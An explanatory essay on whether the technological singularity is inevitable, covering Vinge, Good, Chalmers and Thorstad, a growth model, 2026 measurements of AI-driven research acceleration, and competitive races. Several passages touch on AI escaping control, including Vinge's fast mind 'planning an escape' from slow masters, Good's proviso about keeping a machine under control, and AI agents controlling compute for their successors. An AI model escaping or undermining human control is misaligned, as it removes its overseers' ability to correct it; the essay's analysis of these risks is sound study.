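# Whether the technological singularity is inevitable, and whether space settlement could hedge against it

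## What the technological singularity means

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology creates minds that surpass humans in every intellectual respect, and after which human models can no longer predict events. The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will. In a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he considered futures without it and called self-sufficient settlements off Earth humanity's best hope for long-term survival. Judging how long humanity might last requires a view on both kinds of future.

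### Vinge's definition

Vinge says in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* that he first put the idea in print in January 1983, in an opinion piece for *Omni* magazine. In the 1993 essay he wrote that technology would bring about the change by creating entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and he described the singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". By 2007 he had a more demanding definition, in which the new creatures would surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension and later events would be as unimaginable to people "as opera is to a flatworm". He said humans might become these creatures as well as build them.

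The definition joins a cause (superhuman minds) to a consequence (the failure of human foresight), and Vinge cared most about the cause. He called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" and expected that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody would properly absorb. Later in the same essay, he also called the "intellectual runaway" that superhuman minds would set off the essence. The 2007 definition leaves out the runaway, which is probably the better choice because whether anyone can make a superhuman mind is a separate question from whether that mind would go on to make better ones.

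### Acceleration, the horizon and the explosion

The word "singularity" predates Vinge's use of it. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial essay for his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Ulam's one-sentence account doesn't mention thinking machines, and Vinge also remarked that von Neumann appeared to have normal progress in mind.

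An essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which studies the risks of advanced AI, sorts later discussions into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) credits this sorting to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Chalmers links the event horizon with Vinge, the intelligence explosion with the statistician I. J. Good, and accelerating change with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book helped to popularise the word "singularity".

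Accelerating change is the view that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up, while people expect only about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. In its strong form, the view is that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, that forecasters can use to predict the future. If those curves still work after the supposed singularity, that contradicts the event horizon, the idea that prediction fails beyond a certain point.

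An exponential curve does not contain a singularity in the mathematical sense either. A quantity that doubles every year is still finite in every year. A mathematical singularity needs something like 1/(*T* − *t*), which passes every finite level before the fixed date *T*. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Kurzweil thought this kind of growth unlikely because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Kurzweil preferred a doubly exponential curve, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, making the curve extremely steep but still finite at every date. Vinge's singularity does not require infinite growth either, only minds that far surpass human ones.

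The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". As Ord notes, Good only implied that each machine would build a better successor. Later writers made this explicit, and "intelligence explosion" now usually means a feedback loop in which machines design better machines, each generation arriving sooner than the last.

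Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quotes this proviso, but Chalmers ends his quotation just before it. Good took the danger seriously but still wanted the machine. The abstract of his 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. Six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had written that the explosion might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he wrote, was to give them the aim of serving people.

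A world could have any one of these without the other two. For example, it would have only acceleration if human engineers doubled the speed of computers every two years for a century. Speed would rise about a quadrillionfold, with each doubling adding twice as much as the one before, but people could still predict the speed thirty years ahead.

A horizon beyond which nobody can foresee events could arise without accelerating progress or a loop of self-improvement. Suppose that in an otherwise stagnant century, biologists find an embryo treatment that produces a few dozen people far more intelligent than anyone born before them, and that nobody, including these new people, can improve the treatment. Chalmers would call the method not extendible. The event would still be a singularity by Vinge's 2007 definition, because nobody could foresee what these people would do.

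An intelligence explosion might happen without a technological singularity if it were confined to a board game. Programs would write better programs for playing the game, at shrinking intervals, until play was perfect and the process stopped. If the skill didn't carry over to anything else, other technology would keep advancing at its old pace, and the world would look much the same a year later.

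Evidence for one of these ideas therefore does not by itself support the others. A chart showing that transistors keep getting cheaper is good evidence of acceleration, but without further argument it is not evidence that a machine will outthink people, or that such a machine could design its successor.

### Four routes and two kinds of superhuman mind

Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arrive. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and smarter than people. Large computer networks and their users might together "wake up" as superhuman entities. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the user counts as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

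He was also more confident because there were several routes. But the routes are not fully independent. He noted himself that computers, networks and interfaces all depend on better hardware. A stall in hardware would therefore delay all three.

Vinge thought the network and interface routes, which he called intelligence amplification, were easier than building a mind from nothing, because the human brain already contains solutions to the hardest problems. He guessed in 1993 that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He had hoped these routes would also be safer but became unsure, because amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite" and humans have traits shaped by millions of years of deadly competition, which a newly designed creature might lack.

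Others doubt that biological enhancement can go very far. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter thinks physical and biological limits probably rule out a singularity that relies on drugs or genetic engineering. If people wire computers into their brains, he expects the intelligence explosion to happen in the artificial part, until the biological part is superfluous. Chalmers likewise treats the enhanced brain as at best a first stage. These doubts are about runaway growth in intelligence, so enhanced people might still pass Vinge's threshold and then stop improving.

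Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind would be human in quality but much faster. He illustrated this by asking readers to imagine being locked at home, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Two weeks for the masters would give the prisoner about 38,000 years to plan an escape. A strongly superhuman mind would have a different quality of thought. Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like, but he asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" in a greatly sped-up dog's mind would ever produce one human insight. At a millionfold speedup, those years would pass in less than nine hours, presumably without changing the kind of thinking the dog could do.

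Hutter makes the same point by noting that humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, without being faster, even if nobody can say exactly why. If a mind and its surroundings speed up by the same factor, nothing changes for the mind. If only the mind speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation, which should improve its decisions. But new information then arrives much more slowly from its perspective, and there may be a limit to how much it can learn by thinking about a few facts.

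The difference matters for the horizon because if the new minds were merely fast, people could in principle record their activity and replay it slowly. Hutter thinks outsiders could follow such a recording if human intelligence is near the top of the possible range. A slow replay would be useless for understanding strongly superhuman minds, and Vinge's comparison to a flatworm at the opera applies only to those minds. It is not settled whether intelligence can go far beyond the human level. Hutter sees no good argument that humans are near the top, but says he cannot rule it out.

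### The undefined word

In *The Singularity*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco, the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling (2004) dismissed much of this as "sci-fi handwaving around this magic term 'intelligence'". He said that people who fail to define their terms can easily divide by zero and arrive at infinite speed. He also turned Vinge's fallback case against him, saying that a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed, seemed a great description of the present.

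The complaint about definitions is fair, and Ord shows that a usable definition of intelligence has to settle several questions. It must specify whether intelligence means capability or capability per unit of input, such as training data or computing power. A machine that needs a million times more examples than a child may be more capable than the child, but less capable per example. The definition must also specify which abilities count and how heavily, or there is no way to rank a machine that is better at proofs and worse at planning. Finally, it must fix a numerical scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength that gives the odds of winning, and by that measure the same programs have improved exponentially.

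One of Ord's examples is a literal version of Sterling's joke. Engineers often rate a system by its mean time between failures, which is running time divided by the number of failures. When the system stops making mistakes, the divisor is zero and the rating goes to infinity. The infinity comes only from the choice of measure, since the same system's percentage of right answers rises to just 100.

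Researchers have answered the complaint in two ways. One is to define intelligence, as Hutter and a colleague do when they call it the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They give every agent a score between zero and one by averaging its expected performance over all environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. This specifies which abilities count, how much each counts, and the scale. Because the score cannot exceed one, an intelligence explosion measured this way must level off, though possibly far above any human's score.

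Chalmers makes the argument without the word "intelligence". He assumes that there is a self-amplifying capacity *G*, possibly programming ability, such that a system with more *G* is proportionately better at building systems with *G*. He also assumes that humans can build something with more *G* than they have, and that some capacity *H* that people care about, such as a kind of reasoning, rises when *G* rises far enough. If these assumptions hold, *H* explodes along with *G* unless something intervenes. This avoids the vagueness of "intelligence" but leaves open the factual question of how far programming skill carries over to other abilities.

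Sterling's objection is stronger against the intelligence explosion than against the singularity as Vinge defined it in 2007. How fast intelligence is growing depends on the scale used to measure it, but a machine that surpasses humans in every dimension does so on any scale and however the dimensions are weighted. One still has to list the dimensions and say what resources the machine and the humans may use. Requiring superiority in every dimension also makes the test very strict, since a machine that outdid every living mathematician but could not write a decent novel would fail it.

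### Superintelligence, risk and settlement

A superintelligence is a mind, most likely an artificial one, that far surpasses the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Chalmers says it should be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Vinge thought physical extinction was one possible result of a singularity, and suspected that it might not be the most frightening.

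A hedge is a measure that helps if the main plan fails, so it must not fail for the same reasons.

A self-sufficient settlement is a community off Earth that could survive and reproduce its people and technology indefinitely if all supplies from Earth stopped. An outpost of any size that depends on Earth for spare parts does not qualify, because it would eventually die if Earth were lost. In a note in his 2007 talk, Vinge said he was not proposing such settlements as an alternative to the singularity or a way to evade it. He thought they would probably also be important in futures with a singularity, though there they would be "embedded in inconceivabilities".

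## Whether technological change could run away

Vinge claims that the singularity will happen if it can, which leaves open whether it can. Chalmers makes the most careful case that it can. He breaks Good's argument for an intelligence explosion into premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

### Three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" to mean one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" to mean a superintelligence. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. He is more cautious about timing than most believers in a singularity have been.

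Each premise of Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. Chalmers deliberately keeps the definition narrow, because if anything that prevented a singularity counted as a defeater, his conclusion would be trivially true. A discovery that no machine can exceed human intelligence would refute his argument rather than count as a defeater, because there would be no capacity to block.

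Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey physical laws, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Something that behaves like an intelligent human counts as AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. A critic can answer that evolution needed extraordinary luck, or a history too long to repeat. Chalmers admits this, and also that every path to AI had proved surprisingly hard by the time he wrote.

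The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Biological reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Simulating a brain more accurately only gives a closer copy of the same brain. A learning algorithm is more promising because its designers can improve it or train it for longer. The leading systems of 2026 come from machine learning, so if machines of this kind reach human level, people will already know how to develop the method further. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the upper limit of intelligence with humans, though a sceptic could still hold that it did.

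The third premise uses Good's reasoning. Suppose a machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its makers. It is also a better designer, so it builds a successor at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and each successor does the same. After 49 such steps, the latest machine is at least a hundred times as intelligent as the original makers. This works only if any proportional gain in intelligence brings at least as large a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

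The thesis could fail even if machines kept improving forever. If a 10 percent gain in one generation led to a 5 percent gain in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the total gain would never reach 22 percent. But the thesis only has to hold for one type of machine, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

Chalmers calls diminishing returns of this sort a structural obstacle, along with a ceiling on intelligence. He also discusses correlation obstacles, where some capacity such as programming grows rapidly but the abilities people care about barely improve. The defeaters are his third category, manifestation obstacles. He notes that most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or some other resource, though he expects available energy to last for many generations of machines. If something prevents a singularity, he thinks it will most likely be a lack of motivation,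 because people or the machines may not want to build the next generation.

There may also be a way around the third premise. *From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 Google DeepMind paper led by Hutter and the company's co-founder Shane Legg, considers machines that never get past human level but keep growing in number. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a thousand copies that multiply tenfold every year become 100 million in five years. If they share what they learn and think a hundred times faster than people, together they would amount to a superintelligence. This argument replaces the proportionality thesis with the assumption that the number of machines the world's computers can run will grow a hundred-thousandfold. The resulting superintelligence would also be closer to Vinge's weakly superhuman mind than to his strongly superhuman one.

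### Vinge's doubts and the proofs of 2026

In 1993 Vinge allowed that the singularity might never come, citing the arguments of the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, and the possibility that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed.

AI's mathematical results in 2026 are relevant to each of these. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach until near the end, when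 by his own account Claude far outpaced him.

Penrose holds that human thought, and mathematical insight in particular, goes beyond anything an algorithm can do. The practical version of this claim, that ordinary computers will always fall short of the best mathematicians, now looks very hard to defend. Proofs in Lean don't refute the strict version, because they stay inside a formal system, and the strict version rests on Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. But nobody has shown that people escape this limit, and a machine would not need to escape it to surpass them. Chalmers replied instead that Penrose still thinks of the brain as a physical system using unusual quantum processes. If it is, engineers could in principle build machines that use them too.

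Searle argued that a computer might behave intelligently without understanding anything. No proof a machine produces can count against this, since Searle could say the same about a machine that proved every known theorem. Because his argument is compatible with any intelligent behaviour, it gives little reason to doubt a singularity. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, and a machine that designs better machines will change the world whether or not it understands what it is doing.

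The doubt about neurons is more of an engineering question. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Another minority suspected that neurons were so powerful that the gap might be a factor of ten billion. Vinge thought that if the second group was right, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. Computers now have enough power to help settle a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve for 167 years. The brain may still be far more powerful overall if it uses most of its capacity for things like seeing and moving, and machines might then lag in those areas for a long time. That would matter for Vinge's 2007 definition, which requires superiority in every dimension.

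None of this shows that progress will run away, because the third premise is about how fast each generation improves on the last, and a proof is evidence only about what machines can do.

### An equation for runaway growth

Let *A* be the level of technology, and suppose that it grows according to

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^(1 + *e*)

where *k* sets the overall speed and *e* measures how strongly progress feeds on itself. Solving the equation for *e* other than zero, the time it takes to get from *A* to 2*A* is *A*^(−*e*) × (1 − 2^(−*e*))/(*ke*). The next doubling starts from 2*A* instead of *A*, so it takes 2^(−*e*) times as long. If *e* is positive, each doubling is shorter than the one before. If *e* is zero they all take the same time, and if *e* is negative they get longer.

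Here is what happens when the first doubling takes 12 months.

| *e* | First four doublings (months) | Ten doublings, about a thousandfold (months) | Infinitely many doublings (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 24 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 39.7 | 41 |
| 0.1 | 12, 11.2, 10.4, 9.7 | 90 | 179 |
| 0 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 120 | never |
| −0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 33.9 | 898 | never |

With *e* = 0.5, the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 0.707 times as long as the one before, so the whole infinite series takes 12/(1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. The first thousandfold increase takes all but the last five or six weeks of that time. With *e* = −0.5, growth also has no upper limit, but a thousandfold increase takes 75 years.

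The size of *e* matters too, although its sign gets most of the attention. With *e* = 0.1, the curve reaches infinity after about 15 years, but for the first few doublings it would be hard to tell apart from ordinary exponential growth, especially with noisy data.

Chalmers quotes a 1996 example by Yudkowsky in which machines that design computers double their own speed in two years, then in one year, then in six months. This is *e* = 1 with a longer first doubling, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) describes a similar model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18. These numbers follow if human designers keep contributing a constant effort equal to the machine's initial effort.

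No real quantity becomes infinite. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model that fitted hyperbolic growth, the kind with positive *e*, to world population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the total would level off at around 11 billion. Energy, materials or the laws of physics eventually limit any growth of this type, so the important question is how far *A* rises first. Even with a hard ceiling at a thousand times the present level, technology would reach that ceiling in little more than three years if *e* = 0.5.

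### What sets the exponent

Better machines raise *e* by doing more research, but *e* falls as researchers use up the easy ideas and new ones become harder to find.

Suppose that keeping *A* growing at a constant percentage rate requires research effort to rise in proportion to *A*^*β*. The larger *β* is, the faster ideas get harder to find. Suppose also that machines do all the research, and that their effective labour rises in proportion to *A*. This could happen even with a fixed stock of computers, because better software lets each chip run more or better researchers. Then *e* = 1 − *β*, and progress accelerates as long as *β* is below 1.

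*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), has the best-known figures on this question. Thorstad reports its finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, or about 21 times in the period, only because companies put in far more labour and capital. To keep that pace, research effort had to rise eighteenfold, which is a little more than four doublings. Effort therefore doubled about once for every five doublings in the number of transistors, which makes *β* roughly 0.2.

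That number is surprisingly low. Chips improved about three-millionfold while research productivity fell eighteenfold, so the fall is weaker evidence against a runaway than it sounds. If research effort had risen in step with the chips, progress would have accelerated sharply, with *e* = 0.8.

Research productivity looks much worse in other fields. Thorstad cites a fall from over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s, and medicine did not become millions of times better in between. Rich countries raised agricultural research spending by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. AI software might resemble chips or drugs, and its *β* may not be constant.

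Research also needs experiments, and AI experiments need computing power. A Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use to combine inputs, is a simple way to include this. Effort becomes *L*^*α* × *C*^(1 − *α*), where *L* is research labour, *C* is computing power for experiments and *α* is the importance of labour. If only the labour grows with *A*, then *e* = *α* − *β*. If labour and computing are equally important (*α* = 0.5) and *β* is the chip figure of 0.2, then *e* is 0.3. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into about five years and four months.

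However, *α* may not stay fixed. A laboratory with a million brilliant researchers and one computer illustrates why. If the researchers can make up for missing experiments by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones, labour can replace computing power, and *α* rises towards 1 as labour becomes plentiful. If every advance needs a certain number of large experiments regardless of who plans them, *α* falls towards zero, leaving *e* = −*β*, and progress slows down however clever the researchers are. Economists measure how easily labour can replace computing power by the elasticity of substitution. Extra researchers keep helping if it is above 1, but end up waiting for the computers if it is below 1.

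The gains from faster coding have a similar limit. A discussion of a post by Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, considers programmers who spend half their time on other work. If that work is a strict bottleneck, making coding instantaneous can at most double their output of code, so a much larger increase would mean the bottleneck was not that strict.

### Thorstad's objections

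Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, gives five reasons to doubt that intelligence will grow fast enough for an explosion. His criticism is useful because he accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence makes sense as a concept and that machines may approach the human level.

Thorstad argues that it is an extraordinary claim, requiring extraordinary evidence, that exponential or hyperbolic growth will continue until machines are hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. He finds Chalmers's evidence thin, with some reason. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by pointing out that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer when the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the early days of computing, when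 the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He adds that it confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was and didn't design computers.

The singularity as Vinge defined it in 2007 is easier to argue for, because a few large improvements could bring it about without runaway change.

Thorstad's second objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, where the remaining fish are deeper and warier. Replacing human researchers with machines doesn't help, he says, because the difficulty lies in the ideas that remain. He adds that even a small decline in productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement. This is true, but the feedback compounds over the same rounds. Which effect is stronger depends on whether *β* is larger than *α*, and the chip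 figures he cites suggest that *β* need not be larger.

Thorstad next points to bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Mines, power stations and chip factories take time to build. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers used AI a great deal but got less help from it in the laboratory. The bottleneck objection is probably the best of the five for technology in general, since medicines and rockets need physical tests. It is weaker for AI software, where experiments run on computers that already exist. Even if a tenfold limit applied there, researchers could do a decade of work in a year before reaching it, which would be a very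 large change.

The fourth objection is that physical limits will close off ways of improving. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together makes chips overheat. Chalmers replies that there is little reason to think human intelligence is close to these limits. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level thought is evidently possible with a tiny fraction of the power that a data centre uses.

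The last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, where exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad notes that if intelligence had kept pace, computers in 2022 would have been about 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972.

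Bostrom's argument depends a lot on the scale used to measure intelligence, as with the chess ratings that Ord discussed. He defines a system's recalcitrance as the effort it takes to raise its intelligence by one unit, and assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, citing Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. Thorstad objects that research effort rose eighteenfold, which he takes to show that recalcitrance went up. That was the rise in effort per doubling, while effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Bostrom is right about the direction if intelligence is proportional to the number of transistors, and Thorstad is right if it is proportional to the logarithm of that number.

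It seems more useful to ask whether better AI shortens the time it takes to make the next improvement than to argue over the right scale, which is unlikely to settle whether technological change could run away. When Thorstad published his paper in 2024, there was little direct evidence about whether better AI has this effect.

### Measured acceleration

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment for the assessment.

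The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

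When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than others do. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to messier work.

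Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. Including unreleased internal models makes that reading much harder to sustain, and it raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes wishful reading of the data a less likely explanation.

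AI's share of the current acceleration is less certain, but METR guessed it was about 80 percent. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

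Faster progress does not by itself show that AI is causing it. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the best scores on its original index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning. A near-doubling of the pace can therefore come from a new technique. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of capability and none on a fourth, and several different accelerating curves fitted the data about equally well. Estimating *e* would require seeing the pace rise several times in a row, but METR's main figure compares only two periods.

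Outsiders can't check the most important part of the case, because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", as METR put it. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR and Anthropic had already read similar evidence differently. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR calculated from the private version of that report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

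If the doubling is real and AI caused it, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capabilities depend on better algorithms and more training compute. If each usually contributes half of the growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

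Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, research labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so making progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for that, Cotra estimates that labour has to rise roughly tenfold, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

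The estimate suggests that AI is already doing a great deal of useful research, but it also assumes that ten times the research labour produces only twice the progress. Labour therefore has to keep growing very quickly just to maintain the new pace. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind that judgment is redacted.

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

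A month later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* adds that AI agents now control part of the computing power for developing the next versions of Gemini.

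The two companies may be at different stages, but they also measured different things. Each used its own index, and the scores may not be comparable. METR looked at Anthropic from outside and compared the past year with an earlier period, while Google DeepMind assessed itself and reported whether its index had deviated from its trend. The share of code changes that need a human measures how independently AI works, and that independence could stay low while AI makes each human several times more productive. Companies also have reasons to present their progress differently to people worried about safety and to customers.

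Google DeepMind's two statements may be consistent. AI could be a major factor in the company's gains while progress stays on trend, if AI's help only makes up for new ideas getting harder to find. The chip industry, for example, came to need eighteen times as much research effort to keep Moore's law going at the same speed.

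## Why competition is said to make a singularity unavoidable

Vinge thought competition would lead people to start runaway technological change if it was possible, even though they could choose not to. In 1993 he wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", and he expected progress to continue even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were "in deadly fear of it". He thought the economic, military or even artistic advantage of every advance in automation was so attractive that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

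### The steps of Vinge's argument

Vinge makes the argument in two sentences and leaves the reader to supply several steps.

1. Each advance towards superhuman intelligence benefits whoever makes it first.
2. More than one country or company can make the advance.
3. None of them can trust the others to forgo it.
4. Each therefore expects that holding back would cost it the advantage without stopping the advance.
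5. So nobody holds back, and the advances continue until they reach superhuman intelligence or a technical limit.

The argument from competition doesn't require anyone to want a singularity. A bank automates its loan decisions to make them cheaper, and an air force wants drones that react faster than the enemy's. The argument does depend on there being several capable rivals, because if only one country had the necessary chips and engineers, a ban on AI development there would work.

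Vinge applied the same reasoning to safety. He thought any rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would also make it clearly less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous design.

Vinge was less fatalistic than his famous sentence suggests. In a later talk, Vinge (2005) called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely future without a catastrophe. He also thought people could influence how it starts, even if the best way to do so is hard to identify. The start mattered to him because he was hopeful about a transition that took years but found it very hard to be hopeful about one that took less than 100 hours. He imagined that a fast transition could happen as the "chaotic climax of a military arms race". The rivalry that makes a singularity hard to prevent may therefore also make it more dangerous.

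### Four meanings of "inevitable"

Calling the singularity inevitable may simply mean that it is certain to happen. Vinge did not think it was certain, since even in 1993 he allowed that it might be impossible.

A weaker claim is that the singularity is certain if it is possible. Vinge made this claim in 1993, but taken literally it is too strong, because an asteroid could wipe out everyone who might have built the machines. A more careful version makes an exception for the collapse of civilisation. In *Should we fear AI and singularity?*, an interview with the consulting firm Roland Berger, Vinge said that if the development was possible, only "civilization-ending catastrophes" could prevent or postpone it.

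Finally, "inevitable" may mean that no single actor can prevent the singularity. Even in this sense, an inevitable singularity might never happen. Similarly, no single driver can prevent a traffic jam, but drivers could prevent one together by leaving at different times.

The competition argument directly supports only this last claim. To show that a singularity will happen if it is possible, unless civilisation collapses, Vinge must also show that the parties able to build superhuman machines will never hold back together. He more or less asserts this when he says that progress would continue even if every government were terrified of it. This is an odd example, because governments that share a fear have an unusually good reason to cooperate.

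### Completion and selection

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives a reason besides rivalry to expect that people will eventually build whatever they can. His technological completion conjecture holds that if efforts at scientific and technological development "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasons that neglected technologies become easier to develop as instruments and general knowledge improve. A project that would need a national programme today might need only a small team in a century.

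The conjecture is a useful comparison because it doesn't assume that anyone is in a hurry. It sets no date and makes an explicit exception for a world where research stops. Bostrom also describes two ways it could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to ever develop, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even while other research continued. The second case would be a successful refusal, so the conjecture can't be used as evidence that refusal will fail.

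Bostrom adds that people may obtain a capability and not use it. Countries have kept nuclear weapons for decades without firing them. The 2026 post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that advanced AI would be different because, if the people who worry about it are right, making it and "firing" it are the same action.

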